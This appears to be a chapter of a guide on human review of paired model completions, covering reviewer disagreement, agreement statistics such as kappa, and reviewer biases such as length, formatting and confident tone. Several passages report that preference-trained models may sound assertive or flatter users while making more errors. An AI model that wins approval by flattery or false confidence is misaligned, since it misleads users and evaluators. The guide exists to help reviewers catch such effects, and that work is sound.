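The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 14 pairs (8 wins, 3 losses and 3 ties) and different verdicts on 6. In only one of the six did one reviewer call a win and the other a loss. In the other five, one reviewer called a tie and the other didn't.

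### Four sources of disagreement

Two careful people can reach different verdicts because one of them made a slip, because they perceived the text differently, because they read a preference differently, or because they gave different weights to preferences that conflict. The six pairs include all four:

| Prompt about | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | What they disagreed about | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
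| A flat loaf | Win | Loss | Reviewer 2 minded Model B's moral remark more than Model A's false certainty | Weight |
| Tipping in a café | Win | Tie | Reviewer 2 missed Model A's last line, which calls it wrong not to tip | Slip |
| Whether milk will keep until Friday | Win | Tie | Model A wrote "will" and Model B wrote "should", which only Reviewer 1 took as doubt | Perception |
| Cancelling a haircut | Loss | Tie | Model B called late cancellation rude, which only Reviewer 1 counted as moral advice | Reading |
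| Grams in an ounce | Tie | Win | Model A opened with "Good question!", which only Reviewer 2 counted as a greeting | Reading |
| Whether it is wrong to keep a found coin | Tie | Loss | Reviewer 2 penalised Model B for moral advice that the user had asked for | Slip |

Reviewers can usually find the source of a disagreement by comparing the notes they kept for each pair, starting with the passages they copied out. If one of them sees a line they had overlooked and changes their mind at once, the disagreement was a slip. If both had noticed the line, each states the rule they applied to it. If the rules differ, they read the preference differently. If the rules are the same but the reviewers still describe the passage differently, they perceived it differently. If they agree on which completion did better on P1, P2 and P3 but chose different winners, they weighed the preferences differently.

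A slip can simply be corrected. If Reviewer 2 corrected both slips, the two would agree on 16 pairs instead of 14.

A different reading shows a gap in the criterion. It defines moral advice as telling users what is right or wrong to do, and "rude" is a borderline case. Neither reviewer made a mistake, and rereading the completion won't settle the question. The developer has to decide whether P3 covers manners.

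In the disagreement over the loaf, Reviewer 2 departed from the criterion, which puts P2 before P3, so the verdict under it is a win. But Reviewer 1 had chosen that order without hearing from the developer, so Reviewer 2's strong objection to it is a good reason to ask the developer again.

Disagreements are hardest to resolve when reviewers perceive the same wording differently. Some of Model B's users will hear doubt in "It should keep until Friday" and others will hear reassurance. A third reviewer might settle the disagreement, but the developer can still learn from it that the completion expresses uncertainty too faintly for everyone to notice.

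*Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), makes a related distinction between systematic and random variation. People have habits of judgement that recur from text to text, but they also get tired, lose concentration and react to the order of the items. The survey cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. Part of the disagreement between two reviewers therefore comes from each reviewer's own inconsistency, as it did between the judge models that Clifford and colleagues tested. A reviewer can estimate their own inconsistency by judging a few pairs again after a week or so, in a new order and without rereading the old notes.

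### Agreement and kappa

Agreement is the share of pairs on which two reviewers give the same verdict, here 14/20 or 70%. Some of that would happen by luck. If each reviewer kept the same totals but scattered the verdicts over the pairs at random, they would both give a win on 11/20 × 9/20 of the pairs, both give a loss on 4/20 × 5/20, and both call a tie on 5/20 × 6/20. The sum is the agreement expected by chance:

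p_e = 0.2475 + 0.05 + 0.075 = 0.3725

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.70 − 0.3725) / (1 − 0.3725) ≈ 0.52

Here p_o is the observed agreement. The reviewers achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Correcting Reviewer 2's two slips would raise kappa to 0.67.

Kappa can be low simply because one verdict is very common, as with Ahmed and colleagues' annotators. Suppose each reviewer had given 18 wins and 2 losses, with the losses on different pairs. They would agree on 16 of the 20 pairs, or 80%, which is more often than the reviewers in the running example did. But chance agreement would be 82%, so kappa would be −0.11, suggesting no agreement beyond chance.

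One adjusted version of kappa assumes that every label is equally likely instead of using the reviewers' actual totals. With two labels, it equals 2p_o − 1, which is 0.60 in this case. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses this version because most of the labels in its data were "correct". Three experts annotated records of AI systems' reasoning and agreed on 92.6% of the labels, which gave an adjusted kappa of 0.853. They agreed less on how steps in the reasoning were related than on the steps themselves, because the relations required more interpretation.

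Agreement scores adjusted for chance can be misleading when two reviewers label nearly everything a win. They would often agree even without reading closely, so the adjusted score can be low even if they rarely disagree. It is safest to print the full table of verdicts beside any single figure. A sample of 20 pairs also gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers agree on 70% of them, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 48% to 85%.

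### The same verdicts can give 70%, 82.5% or 92%

Published agreement figures are hard to compare because researchers count ties differently. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a paper about training models on people's choices between summaries, excludes every comparison on which either person was indifferent. On the rest, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. In the running example, both reviewers picked a winner on 12 pairs and picked the same one on 11, so the same method would give 92% agreement.

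Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Labellers in a separate group, whose choices were not used in training, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

*LIMA* (2023) reports agreement with half credit for ties. LIMA was a language model trained on only 1,000 examples of good responses, and people compared its completions with those of five other models. Two annotators scored one point for the same verdict, half a point if only one of them called a tie, and nothing for opposite choices. On 50 shared pairs, two crowd workers scored 82%, a crowd worker and one of the study's authors 81%, and two of the authors 78%. The two reviewers in the running example would score

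(14 + 5 × 0.5) / 20 = 82.5%

These reviewers gave the same verdict on only 70% of the pairs. With half credit, chance alone would give them a score of about 57%. Their agreement is therefore weaker than it looks beside the LIMA figures.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent study that used harder material. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own work, such as legal documents, financial spreadsheets and engineering designs. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one by a human professional and the rest by models. They ranked the work and explained their choices in detail. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

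The researchers scored each judgement as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement between two experts with scores H₁ and H₂ as 1 − |H₁ − H₂|, then averaged it over pairs of experts and pieces of work. As in LIMA's method, a pair gets half credit when only one of them calls a tie. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time by this measure, and an automated grader built on a language model agreed with them 66% of the time. The five-point gap looks small partly because the experts' agreement with one another was well below 100%.

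Patwardhan and colleagues also gave other experts some of the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human professional's. In about 23% of the ratings, the new experts thought the model's work was better. Experts with long experience can evidently disagree even after an hour of attention, although these experts were judging overall quality, not a short list of preferences.

### Agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are right

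Disagreement limits the combined accuracy of two reviewers. If each pair has one correct verdict under the criterion, at most one reviewer can be right about each of the six pairs on which they differ. Even if both are right about the other 14, at most 34 of their 40 verdicts are correct, or 85%. But high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the reviewers could agree on all 20 pairs and be wrong about every one, for instance if both had misunderstood P2 in the same way.

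The published figures also give little reason to treat agreement as a measure of skill. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's training labellers with a screening test, but the second group of labellers, who hadn't taken it, agreed more. The crowd workers who judged LIMA's completions agreed slightly more than the researchers who ran the study. That difference is about two of the 50 pairs and may be chance, but it doesn't suggest that knowing more about the project produced more agreement.

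Agreement also depends on which pairs the reviewers compare. Patwardhan and colleagues found more agreement on the work of weaker models, because experts could more easily distinguish that work from a professional's. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85%. A developer could raise the 70% agreement in the running example by adding prompts on which Model A is obviously worse, without making either reviewer better at judging the difficult ones.

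### What people disagree about

The most direct evidence on the causes comes from two large collections of human judgements of completions, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. These judgements had previously been published only in combined form, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained each annotator's judgements for *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the completions in each of about 10,000 pairs and could call either one slightly or significantly better, or choose a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each completion from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtracted one completion's score from the other's to get a preference.

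"Diverging Preferences" counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which completion was better, but excludes pairs on which everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference. 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, at least one annotator significantly preferred one completion while at least one other significantly preferred the other completion.

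Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a reversal lowers kappa much more than a disagreement between a win and a tie. With this weighting, the running example's kappa would be 0.66 instead of 0.52. The scales differ, so the comparison is only approximate, but real annotators who judged by general preference seem to have agreed much less than the two invented reviewers.

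To find out why, the researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each collection. Three of them then applied it to 50 new pairs from each. The most relevant causes for a reviewer are these:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
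| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a completion | 14% | 24% |

Annotators could disagree about a pair for several reasons, so the percentages don't add up to 100%. One HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One completion described the server's virtues in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators could reasonably prefer either because the prompt didn't say which kind of pretending the user wanted. In a MultiPref pair, a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

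Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The large share for length and format supports this, but less strongly than it seems to, because the list of causes has no category for an annotator who read carelessly or clicked the wrong button. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the completions, such as false statements, which annotators may miss or consider unimportant. A researcher looking at a disputed pair afterwards will nearly always find some difference in length or format that could explain the dispute, even if the real cause was inattention. The three researchers' labels also matched only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 for one collection and 0.58 for the other when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement.

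Even so, the table is encouraging for a reviewer with a written criterion. The annotators had to decide for themselves how much length mattered. The criterion in the running example excludes length, formatting and style, so two reviewers who follow it shouldn't disagree because of them.

### Seeing the same thing and choosing differently

Two people who disagree about which completion is better may still agree on what each one is like. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by separating perception from prioritization. Perception is a judge's view of which response has more of an attribute, such as detail, humour or caution. Prioritization is how much each attribute counts towards the overall choice.

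Seven people compared 23 pairs of responses. The researchers chose 21 of these pairs because judge models disagreed about them, and included the other two as controls. Each person first chose the better response and then answered two or three questions about attributes. On the 21 disputed pairs, two people made the same overall choice in 57.6% of comparisons, but gave the same answers about attributes in 92.8%.

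These people apparently saw much the same differences but valued them differently. But the study was small, and its design made that result more likely. The researchers picked pairs whose differences were easy to inspect, and chose which attributes to ask about. Low overall agreement was likely, because models had already disagreed on these pairs. Answering the overall question first may also have influenced the later answers. On the two controls, the pattern reversed, with 100% agreement on the overall choice and 84.7% on attributes. Cao and colleagues accept that the human results show only that the pattern can occur, not how common it is.

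On a much larger scale, with 21 judge models and 87 attributes, the judges also agreed more on individual attributes than on which response was better overall. On the 11,524 pairs of responses that divided the models most, out of 50,013, agreement was 49.8% on the overall choice and 84.3% on attributes. In one case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, although all 19 found the same plan more specific.

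The researchers then estimated how much each attribute counted for each model, using

P(judge chooses A) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is +1 if response A has more of an attribute, −1 if response B does and 0 if the judge gave no consistent answer. Each w is the weight of that attribute, b allows for a general leaning towards one side, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The weights of 19 of the models still differed considerably when fitted to the same set of attribute judgements, with an average correlation of 0.575 between models. Refitting a model's weights to each data set's labels, without changing its attribute judgements, raised average agreement with those labels from 66.48% to 71.97%.

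The high agreement on attributes depends on how Cao and colleagues filtered the answers. They asked about each attribute twice, with the responses in both orders, and counted an answer only if it stayed the same, but they asked for the overall choice in only one order. When they used just the first answer about each attribute, the advantage disappeared: agreement was 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% on the overall choice. The models therefore agreed mainly on differences clear enough for each to judge consistently.

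Agreement was also much lower on some important attributes. When two models chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. Reviewers can likewise disagree about facts as well as priorities. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know how long milk keeps may disagree with a colleague about whether there was any real uncertainty for Model B to mention.

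### Do stated preferences remove subjectivity?

Stated preferences probably remove much of the disagreement between reviewers. Without a list, each reviewer decides what makes a completion good, and evidence from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 suggests that people differ most over length and presentation. P1, P2 and P3 replace that broad question with three narrower ones, which are closer to the attribute questions on which Cao and colleagues found high agreement. The list also lets the developer settle some disagreements. If one reviewer likes warm openings and another finds them tiresome, neither is wrong. But if they disagree about whether "Good question!" counts as a greeting, the developer can answer in a sentence, and the answer applies to every later pair.

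The counterargument is that the list only moves subjectivity into its interpretation. Reviewers may argue about what "rude" and "should" mean instead of about quality, and each new definition adds more words to interpret. Cao and colleagues make a similar point about rubrics, which name the criteria but leave the judge to decide how much each one matters and what to do when they conflict. When they gave four judge models a rubric of six attributes, all four agreed more with the reference labels. Setting the weights of the same six attributes directly improved agreement even more for three of the models, and about equally for the fourth.

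One organisation may weigh its criteria differently for different purposes. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first while it was training InstructGPT, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A labeller who read the same two responses the same way both times could therefore have correctly chosen a different one each time.

GDPval gives some further support for this view. Its experts rated 89% of the task instructions as well specified, yet they agreed only 71% of the time, even with half credit for ties. But the instructions described the work to produce, not how to rank two finished pieces, so they left more to the graders' judgement than a criterion should.

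The first case seems stronger if the developer is available to answer questions. Of the six disagreements in the running example, only the one about milk would remain after the reviewers corrected their slips and the developer ruled on manners, greetings and the order of P2 and P3. If the developer isn't available, the reviewers have to make those rulings themselves, and the second case becomes much harder to dismiss.

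### Reducing disagreement without hiding it

Trial pairs are the easiest remedy because they reveal problems before the real judging begins. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, required annotators to judge at least 9 out of 10 easy pairs correctly before they could start. Easy pairs identify people who are careless or have misunderstood the task, but they can't show whether two careful people read P3 differently. That takes borderline pairs, such as one in which a completion calls something rude.

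Reviewers will still have questions during the judging. Ouyang and colleagues answered their reviewers' questions in a shared chat room, where everyone could see the answers. This works well as long as the questions are about the criterion ("Do manners count?") and not the pair ("Which of these would you choose?"), because a reviewer who has seen a colleague's choice can no longer give an independent verdict.

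The two reviewers should discuss their verdicts after both have handed them all in, but before anyone opens the key showing which model wrote which completion. They go through the pairs on which they differ, show each other the passages they relied on and identify the source of each disagreement. Either may correct a slip, noting the reason, but nobody should change a verdict merely to reach agreement, since the more confident or senior person would tend to win. The developer should receive both the original and the corrected verdicts. The agreement figure should come from the originals, because agreement after discussion may be close to 100% without indicating how a third person would have judged the pairs alone.

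If the discussion exposes a gap in the criterion, the reviewers amend it and judge all 20 pairs again, as they would for a gap found during judging. For instance, if they decide that remarks about manners count as moral advice, this could also affect pairs where both reviewers had ignored such remarks. They also need new pairs to test whether the new wording has improved agreement, because they would remember what they had decided together about the old ones.

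Adding more reviewers and taking a majority vote helps with some kinds of disagreement. If three reviewers each make an independent slip on 10% of the pairs and there are only two possible verdicts, at least two of them will slip on the same pair

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of the time. The majority verdict is then wrong much less often than any one reviewer's. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports a gain of this sort. Taking the most common choice of three labellers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

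Majority voting is much less useful when reviewers weigh the preferences differently. Suppose five people judge ten pairs like the one about the loaf. Three always put P2 first, and the other two always put P3 first. Model B wins all ten pairs by majority, although 40% of the individual verdicts were losses. Adding more people would only measure more precisely which priority is popular among those recruited, and the developer may not share that priority. Xu and Jurgens warn that majority voting can also let non-experts outvote the real experts on a difficult question and can hide the views of minorities.

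When two reviewers disagree, there is no majority. They can tell the developer that they both preferred Model B's completion on 8 pairs and Model A's on 3, that they both judged 3 to be ties, and that they disagreed on the other 6, and why. The developer could then settle the verdict on the loaf by ranking P2 and P3.

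## Biases that reviewers share

The two reviewers in the running example found their six disagreements by comparing their verdicts. That comparison can't reveal a mistake they both made. If both favour longer completions, they will often give the same wrong verdict. Their agreement will rise, and they will credit the model that writes more with wins that the stated preferences don't support.

Suppose two models fit a criterion equally well on 20 prompts, the reviewers must always choose a winner, and Model B's completion is the longer one on 14 prompts. Reviewers who guessed would agree on half the pairs and give Model B half the wins, on average. Reviewers who each independently pick the longer completion 80% of the time would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the pairs. Model B's share of the wins would be

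0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

A majority vote among three such reviewers would pick the longer completion about 66% of the time, more often than one reviewer alone. Adding reviewers reduces random errors but strengthens a bias they share.

### Why votes alone can't reveal it

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that votes can show how reviewers' biases differ, but not how much bias they have in common. In their model, reviewer k chooses Response 1 with probability

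σ(r₁ − r₂ + θₖ(δ₁ − δ₂))

Here r is the quality of a response, δ is 1 if the response has some feature (such as being long) and 0 if it doesn't, and θₖ is how strongly reviewer k favours that feature. As before, σ turns the sum into a probability.

Suppose only Response 1 is long. If it is better by 0.9 and two reviewers have biases towards length of 0.1 and 0.5, the sums of quality difference and bias are 1.0 and 1.4. The sums are the same if it is better by only 0.4 and the biases are 0.6 and 1.0. When the same shift applies to every long response, the two cases cannot be distinguished with any number of votes. We can infer from the votes that the second reviewer favours length by 0.4 more than the first, but not how much either reviewer favours it.

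Removing one reviewer at a time doesn't reveal a bias that all the reviewers share. When Yang and colleagues left out each of their lawyers in turn, the share of comparisons won by the answer intended to be better stayed between 66.1% and 67.5%. This shows that no single lawyer caused the result, but the figures would be just as stable if every lawyer favoured long answers.

### When a feature is a bias

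A feature of a completion biases the verdicts if it changes them and the written criterion gives no credit for it. This test is more useful than the definition in *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of language models as reviewers, which defines a judge's bias as a systematic preference that human readers don't share. Under that definition, a preference common to all human readers could never be a bias.

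The same feature can pass this test on one preference and fail it on another. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's website for comparing chatbots, mentions "prefix bias", in which the early part of a completion has too much influence on the choice. The first sentence is what the reviewer should weigh under P1, but it becomes a source of bias if its briskness also makes the reviewer more lenient about P2.

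Ferrara and colleagues say that where to draw the line between bias and quality is a normative choice, and that the people affected should help make it. In the running example, that choice is the developer's. If the developer added "explain fully" to the list, some of the extra length that the criterion now excludes would count towards fit.

### Length and formatting

A longer completion looks more thorough and has more chances to include something the reader wanted. Headings and bullet points can make a completion look better organised, whatever it contains.

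Ferrara and colleagues measured both effects in MultiPref, the collection of human comparisons described earlier. They called a response long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and formatted if it contained Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. Long responses won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99), as did formatted ones (log-odds of 0.98). These figures count every win as evidence of bias, even when the longer response was better.

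Other studies find smaller effects. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. In *Judging the Judges*, two people compared 30 pairs that differed in style and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, give or take about 13 points, which is consistent with no preference. MultiPref's effect may look larger partly because Ferrara and colleagues counted only big differences in length.

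In the running example, the same bias can enter twice. If the people whose choices shaped Model B liked long completions, Model B will have learned to write them, and a reviewer with the same taste will report that the training worked. Ferrara and colleagues trained a small model on MultiPref with direct preference optimization, a common method of adjusting a model to people's choices, and its average answer grew from 289 tokens to 385.

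### The length check on the tally

The reviewer can test for this by splitting the verdicts according to which completion was longer. In the running example, the invented figures are:

| Model B's completion | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer (14 prompts) | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Shorter (6 prompts) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The longer completion won 10 + 3 = 13 of the 15 decided prompts. Model B won only 11, so length matches the verdicts more closely than which model wrote the completion. A sign test on 13 out of 15 gives a p-value of about 0.007, so luck is a poor explanation for the link.

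*Skewed Score* (2025) estimates a grader's length bias by including the difference in length in a statistical model of the choices. A rough version is possible by hand. Let m be Model B's advantage at equal length and l the advantage of being longer, both in log-odds. Then

m + l = ln(10/1) = 2.30
m − l = ln(1/3) = −1.10

This gives m = 0.60 and l = 1.70. At equal length, Model B would win about 65% of decided prompts instead of 73%. But with so few verdicts, the 95% interval around that 65% runs from roughly 28% to 89%.

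Neither the count nor the formula proves bias, because length and fit can have a common cause. Under P2, a completion does better if it says what is uncertain, which takes more words. If Model B writes more when something is in doubt, its completions will be longer on the prompts where it wins on P2. Removing the whole effect of length would then remove part of what the developer asked for. There is still some reason to suspect bias, since the preferred completion was the shorter one in both of the developer's example pairs.

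The reviewer can also test whether length affected a verdict by shortening the longer completion. In the pair about the flat loaf, Model B's completion has 60 words and Model A's has 27. Cutting Model B's after its first sentence leaves 24 words, which still give the yeast and a cold kitchen as possible causes and state that the message doesn't show which is to blame. The cut also removes the moral remark, but P2 had already decided the pair. Model B would still win, so its length wasn't needed for that verdict.

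A colleague can make similar cuts to the longer completion in the other 12 pairs that it won, keeping every passage that bears on P1, P2 or P3. Someone who hasn't seen the originals should judge the new versions, because the first reviewer will remember the old verdicts. If most verdicts stay the same, length probably didn't produce them. If many become ties, the first reviewer was probably giving credit for the extra words, which the criterion doesn't allow.

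Another option is to reread pairs of nearly equal length, although 20 prompts may yield only a few. The developer can collect more prompts and pick out the pairs whose completions differ in length by less than, say, 10%. The developer could also generate new versions in which the longer completion becomes the shorter one, as Yang and colleagues did. The new versions may differ in other ways too, so the reviewer should check that the passages relevant to the criterion haven't changed.

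Marking long completions down to compensate for length bias would be a mistake. One of the length corrections that Ferrara and colleagues tested left a model favouring the shorter response. At its published strength, the correction also cut answers to 138 tokens while the share containing Markdown rose to 70%, so reducing one surface feature may have increased another.

### Confident tone

Readers tend to take a firm statement as a sign that the writer knows the subject, and checking whether the writer does takes effort. This matters when judging P2, because the reviewer has to notice doubts that a completion has left out.

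Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects the errors people find. They first had paid annotators mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A separate group scored the same texts for quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the source did.

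For the main experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to vary the tone of the models' responses. They instructed the models to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic; to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive; to use simple language, as if writing for a child; or to use technical terms and long words, as an expert might. One group of annotators judged the 1,500 responses for quality, a second for errors, and a third for assertiveness and complexity. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended.

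The instructions might also have changed how many errors the responses really contained, so the researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. With refusals left out, the shares of responses marked as factually wrong were:

| Hidden instruction | Annotators | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
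| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found that assertive responses were wrong about twice as often as cautious ones. The annotators reported errors in fewer than a third as many assertive responses as cautious ones, so they would have wrongly ranked the assertive tone as more accurate. Complex language did not significantly change the annotators' figures.

Hosking and colleagues admit that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why annotators missed so many more in the assertive responses. The instructions told annotators to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay was 60 pence a pair, so few can have checked thoroughly. A reviewer who has an afternoon for 20 pairs should be able to check more carefully.

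The researchers also found that Llama 2, a model trained with human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses got similar quality scores. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. If preference training has this effect, Model B will sound more confident than Model A, and its errors will be harder to spot.

Before deciding on P2, the reviewer can list the claims that each completion treats as certain and look up any they can't vouch for. For example, "The milk will keep until Friday" is worded too firmly if it depends on when somebody opened the carton. A colleague can also tone down words such as "clearly" and "definitely" in a copy and ask a fresh reader to count the factual errors. If that reader finds more errors than the first reviewer did, the first reviewer may have missed some because of the tone.

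### Errors, admitted limits and the reader's own views

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, looked for similar effects in ordinary use. They sampled about 5,200 choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties and longer conversations. They had GPT-4-Turbo rate both responses in each pair on 29 properties, such as politeness, clarity and freedom from errors. They then estimated a weight α for each property, using the same kind of formula as Cao and colleagues.

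The value σ(α) for a property is the chance that a response wins if it does better on that property and nothing else. A value of 50% means that the property makes no difference. Averaged over different kinds of request, the values for errors were:

| Advantage | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Fewer severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |

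People hardly reacted to errors that weren't severe. Admitting limits was among the three least popular properties of a response in all nine groups of requests that the researchers highlight. When a user had expressed an opinion, supporting it was the most popular property.

To test these findings, the researchers told models to write responses with the properties people liked most or least. Two of the researchers then compared these responses with GPT-4-Turbo's on 80 prompts. GPT-3.5-Turbo won 23.75% of these comparisons with no special instruction, 25% with the popular properties and only 3.75% with the unpopular ones. Because the researchers judged the responses themselves, the size of the drop is less reliable than its direction.

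These results describe visitors who had asked the questions themselves. A user who wants a recipe has good reason to prefer a response that contains one over an admission that the model can't provide it. GPT-4-Turbo also did the labelling, and the researchers agreed with 85.1% of its judgements about errors. Even so, the results are a warning about P2, because the developer has asked for something close to what visitors liked least. A reviewer who follows ordinary taste may penalise a completion for a sentence that should earn it credit under P2.

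In Chatbot Arena, the person who expressed the opinion also cast the vote. In the running example these are different people, so the opinion that may bias the judgement is the reviewer's own. Suppose a user writes, "Homework is pointless for young children, isn't it?" Response 1 agrees, and Response 2 says it depends on the kind of homework. A reviewer who hates homework may think the question has a clear answer and decide P2 doesn't apply.

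A reviewer can guard against favouring completions they agree with by reading all the prompts before any of the completions and marking those on which they hold a firm view. Someone with the opposite view then judges the same pairs. If each reviewer keeps favouring the completion that agrees with them, they aren't basing those verdicts on the criterion. When both reviewers hold the same view, a colleague can reverse the opinion in the prompt and both completions ("Homework is essential for young children, isn't it?") and see whether the reviewers choose by the opinion or by how the completion handles doubt.

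### Evidence that people reward substance

More recent evidence, from the HUMAINE project, is more favourable to human judgement. The project is run by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants and sells human evaluation of AI. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who all work for Prolific, describe the method in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. Participants in the UK and the US chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then said which model was better on four qualities, including task performance and communication style, and which was better overall. The paper covers 28 models and 23,404 people, and its main findings concern the models' ranking, differences between groups of people, and ties.

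The finding about substance appears in Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 report on a later run with 51 models and 50,769 votes for a winner. Prolific used a language model to score the conversations on features that the participants hadn't rated. Wins by a more effective response that didn't rely on length or flattery were 2.49 times as common as wins by a less effective response that was wordier or more flattering (95% interval 2.39 to 2.60).

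Prolific also calculated how much each feature changed the odds of winning when a response had more of it by one standard deviation:

| Feature | All votes | Allowing for each model's general strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

A ratio of 1 means no effect. From an even chance of winning, a ratio of 1.28 raises the chance to 56%, 1.12 raises it to 53%, and 0.96 lowers it to 49%. Length didn't help in HUMAINE, though it did in MultiPref, possibly because HUMAINE's participants were reading answers to their own questions and had to get through every extra paragraph. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair, so most were judging a request that somebody else had written, as the reviewer in the running example does.

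The ratio of 2.5 to 1 leaves out the many votes that belong to neither kind. Prolific puts the gap between the two kinds at about 10 percentage points in mid-2025. At 2.5 to 1, that would mean about 17% of votes for substance, 7% for surface and three-quarters for neither. By 2026 the gap had narrowed to about 6 points, which Prolific attributes to closer competition between models. A language model also judged what counted as "more effective", and outsiders can't rescore the conversations because Prolific doesn't release them.

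Prolific sells people's judgements, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that ordinary people judge well. But it also publishes results that point the other way. It found that people rewarded flattery and that responses whose confidence matched the evidence did slightly worse, with an odds ratio of 0.91. The confidence result fits the earlier findings on assertive tone and admitted limits, so the reviewer should watch confidence at least as closely as length.

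Some biases are shared within a group of people but not by everyone. Petrova and colleagues found that Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among British people over 54. Two reviewers of the same age might therefore agree for reasons the model's other users wouldn't share. But choosing a colleague of a different age is a weak safeguard, because Prolific found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how individuals judge.

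### An overall impression colouring the separate judgements

The halo effect described earlier can undermine separate judgements of P1, P2 and P3. Hosking and colleagues found signs of it when they paired some responses with a response that the same model had written to a different prompt. The misplaced response was obviously irrelevant, and annotators rated it lower more than 97% of the time. They also marked it as containing more factual errors and contradicting itself more often, although neither fault depends on the prompt and annotators had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people formed a low opinion of the whole response, then found faults to match.

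In HUMAINE, a single factor accounts for 65% of the variation in the five ratings each person gave. Prolific interprets this as a halo effect, although a response that is better in every way would produce the same pattern. There is also evidence that participants judged some qualities separately. In about 17% of votes for a winner, the participant preferred the losing model on at least one quality. In the first run, 65% of judgements on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% of overall judgements, so most participants didn't just copy their overall choice into that answer.

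The order of questions can help the reviewer. When Hosking and colleagues had annotators look for particular errors before scoring overall quality, the scores reflected those errors more closely. A reviewer who answers the questions about P1, P2 and P3 before thinking about a winner should also keep closer to the criterion.

A second person can check for a halo by judging only P3 on all 20 pairs, without seeing the other judgements. P3 suits this check because moral advice is usually easy to point to. If the first reviewer recorded moral advice mainly in completions that had already lost on P2, and the second person found it equally often in the winners, the first reviewer's overall impressions probably affected their notes.

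### Expectation, order and tiredness

The studies above provide much less evidence about the last three biases, so the case for guarding against them is based mostly on reasoning about how they would work.

Blinding limits the effect of expecting the newer model to win, but not if the reviewer recognises a model's style. A developer with several reviewers can test for this effect by showing half of them the pairs with the models labelled "older" and "newer", and the other half the same pairs with the labels swapped. If the completions labelled "newer" win more often in both groups, the label is affecting the verdicts. The developer should explain the deception afterwards and leave these verdicts out of the main count.

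*compar:IA* points out that a faster response may seem more fluent or reliable. The reviewer in the running example avoids this bias by reading finished text.

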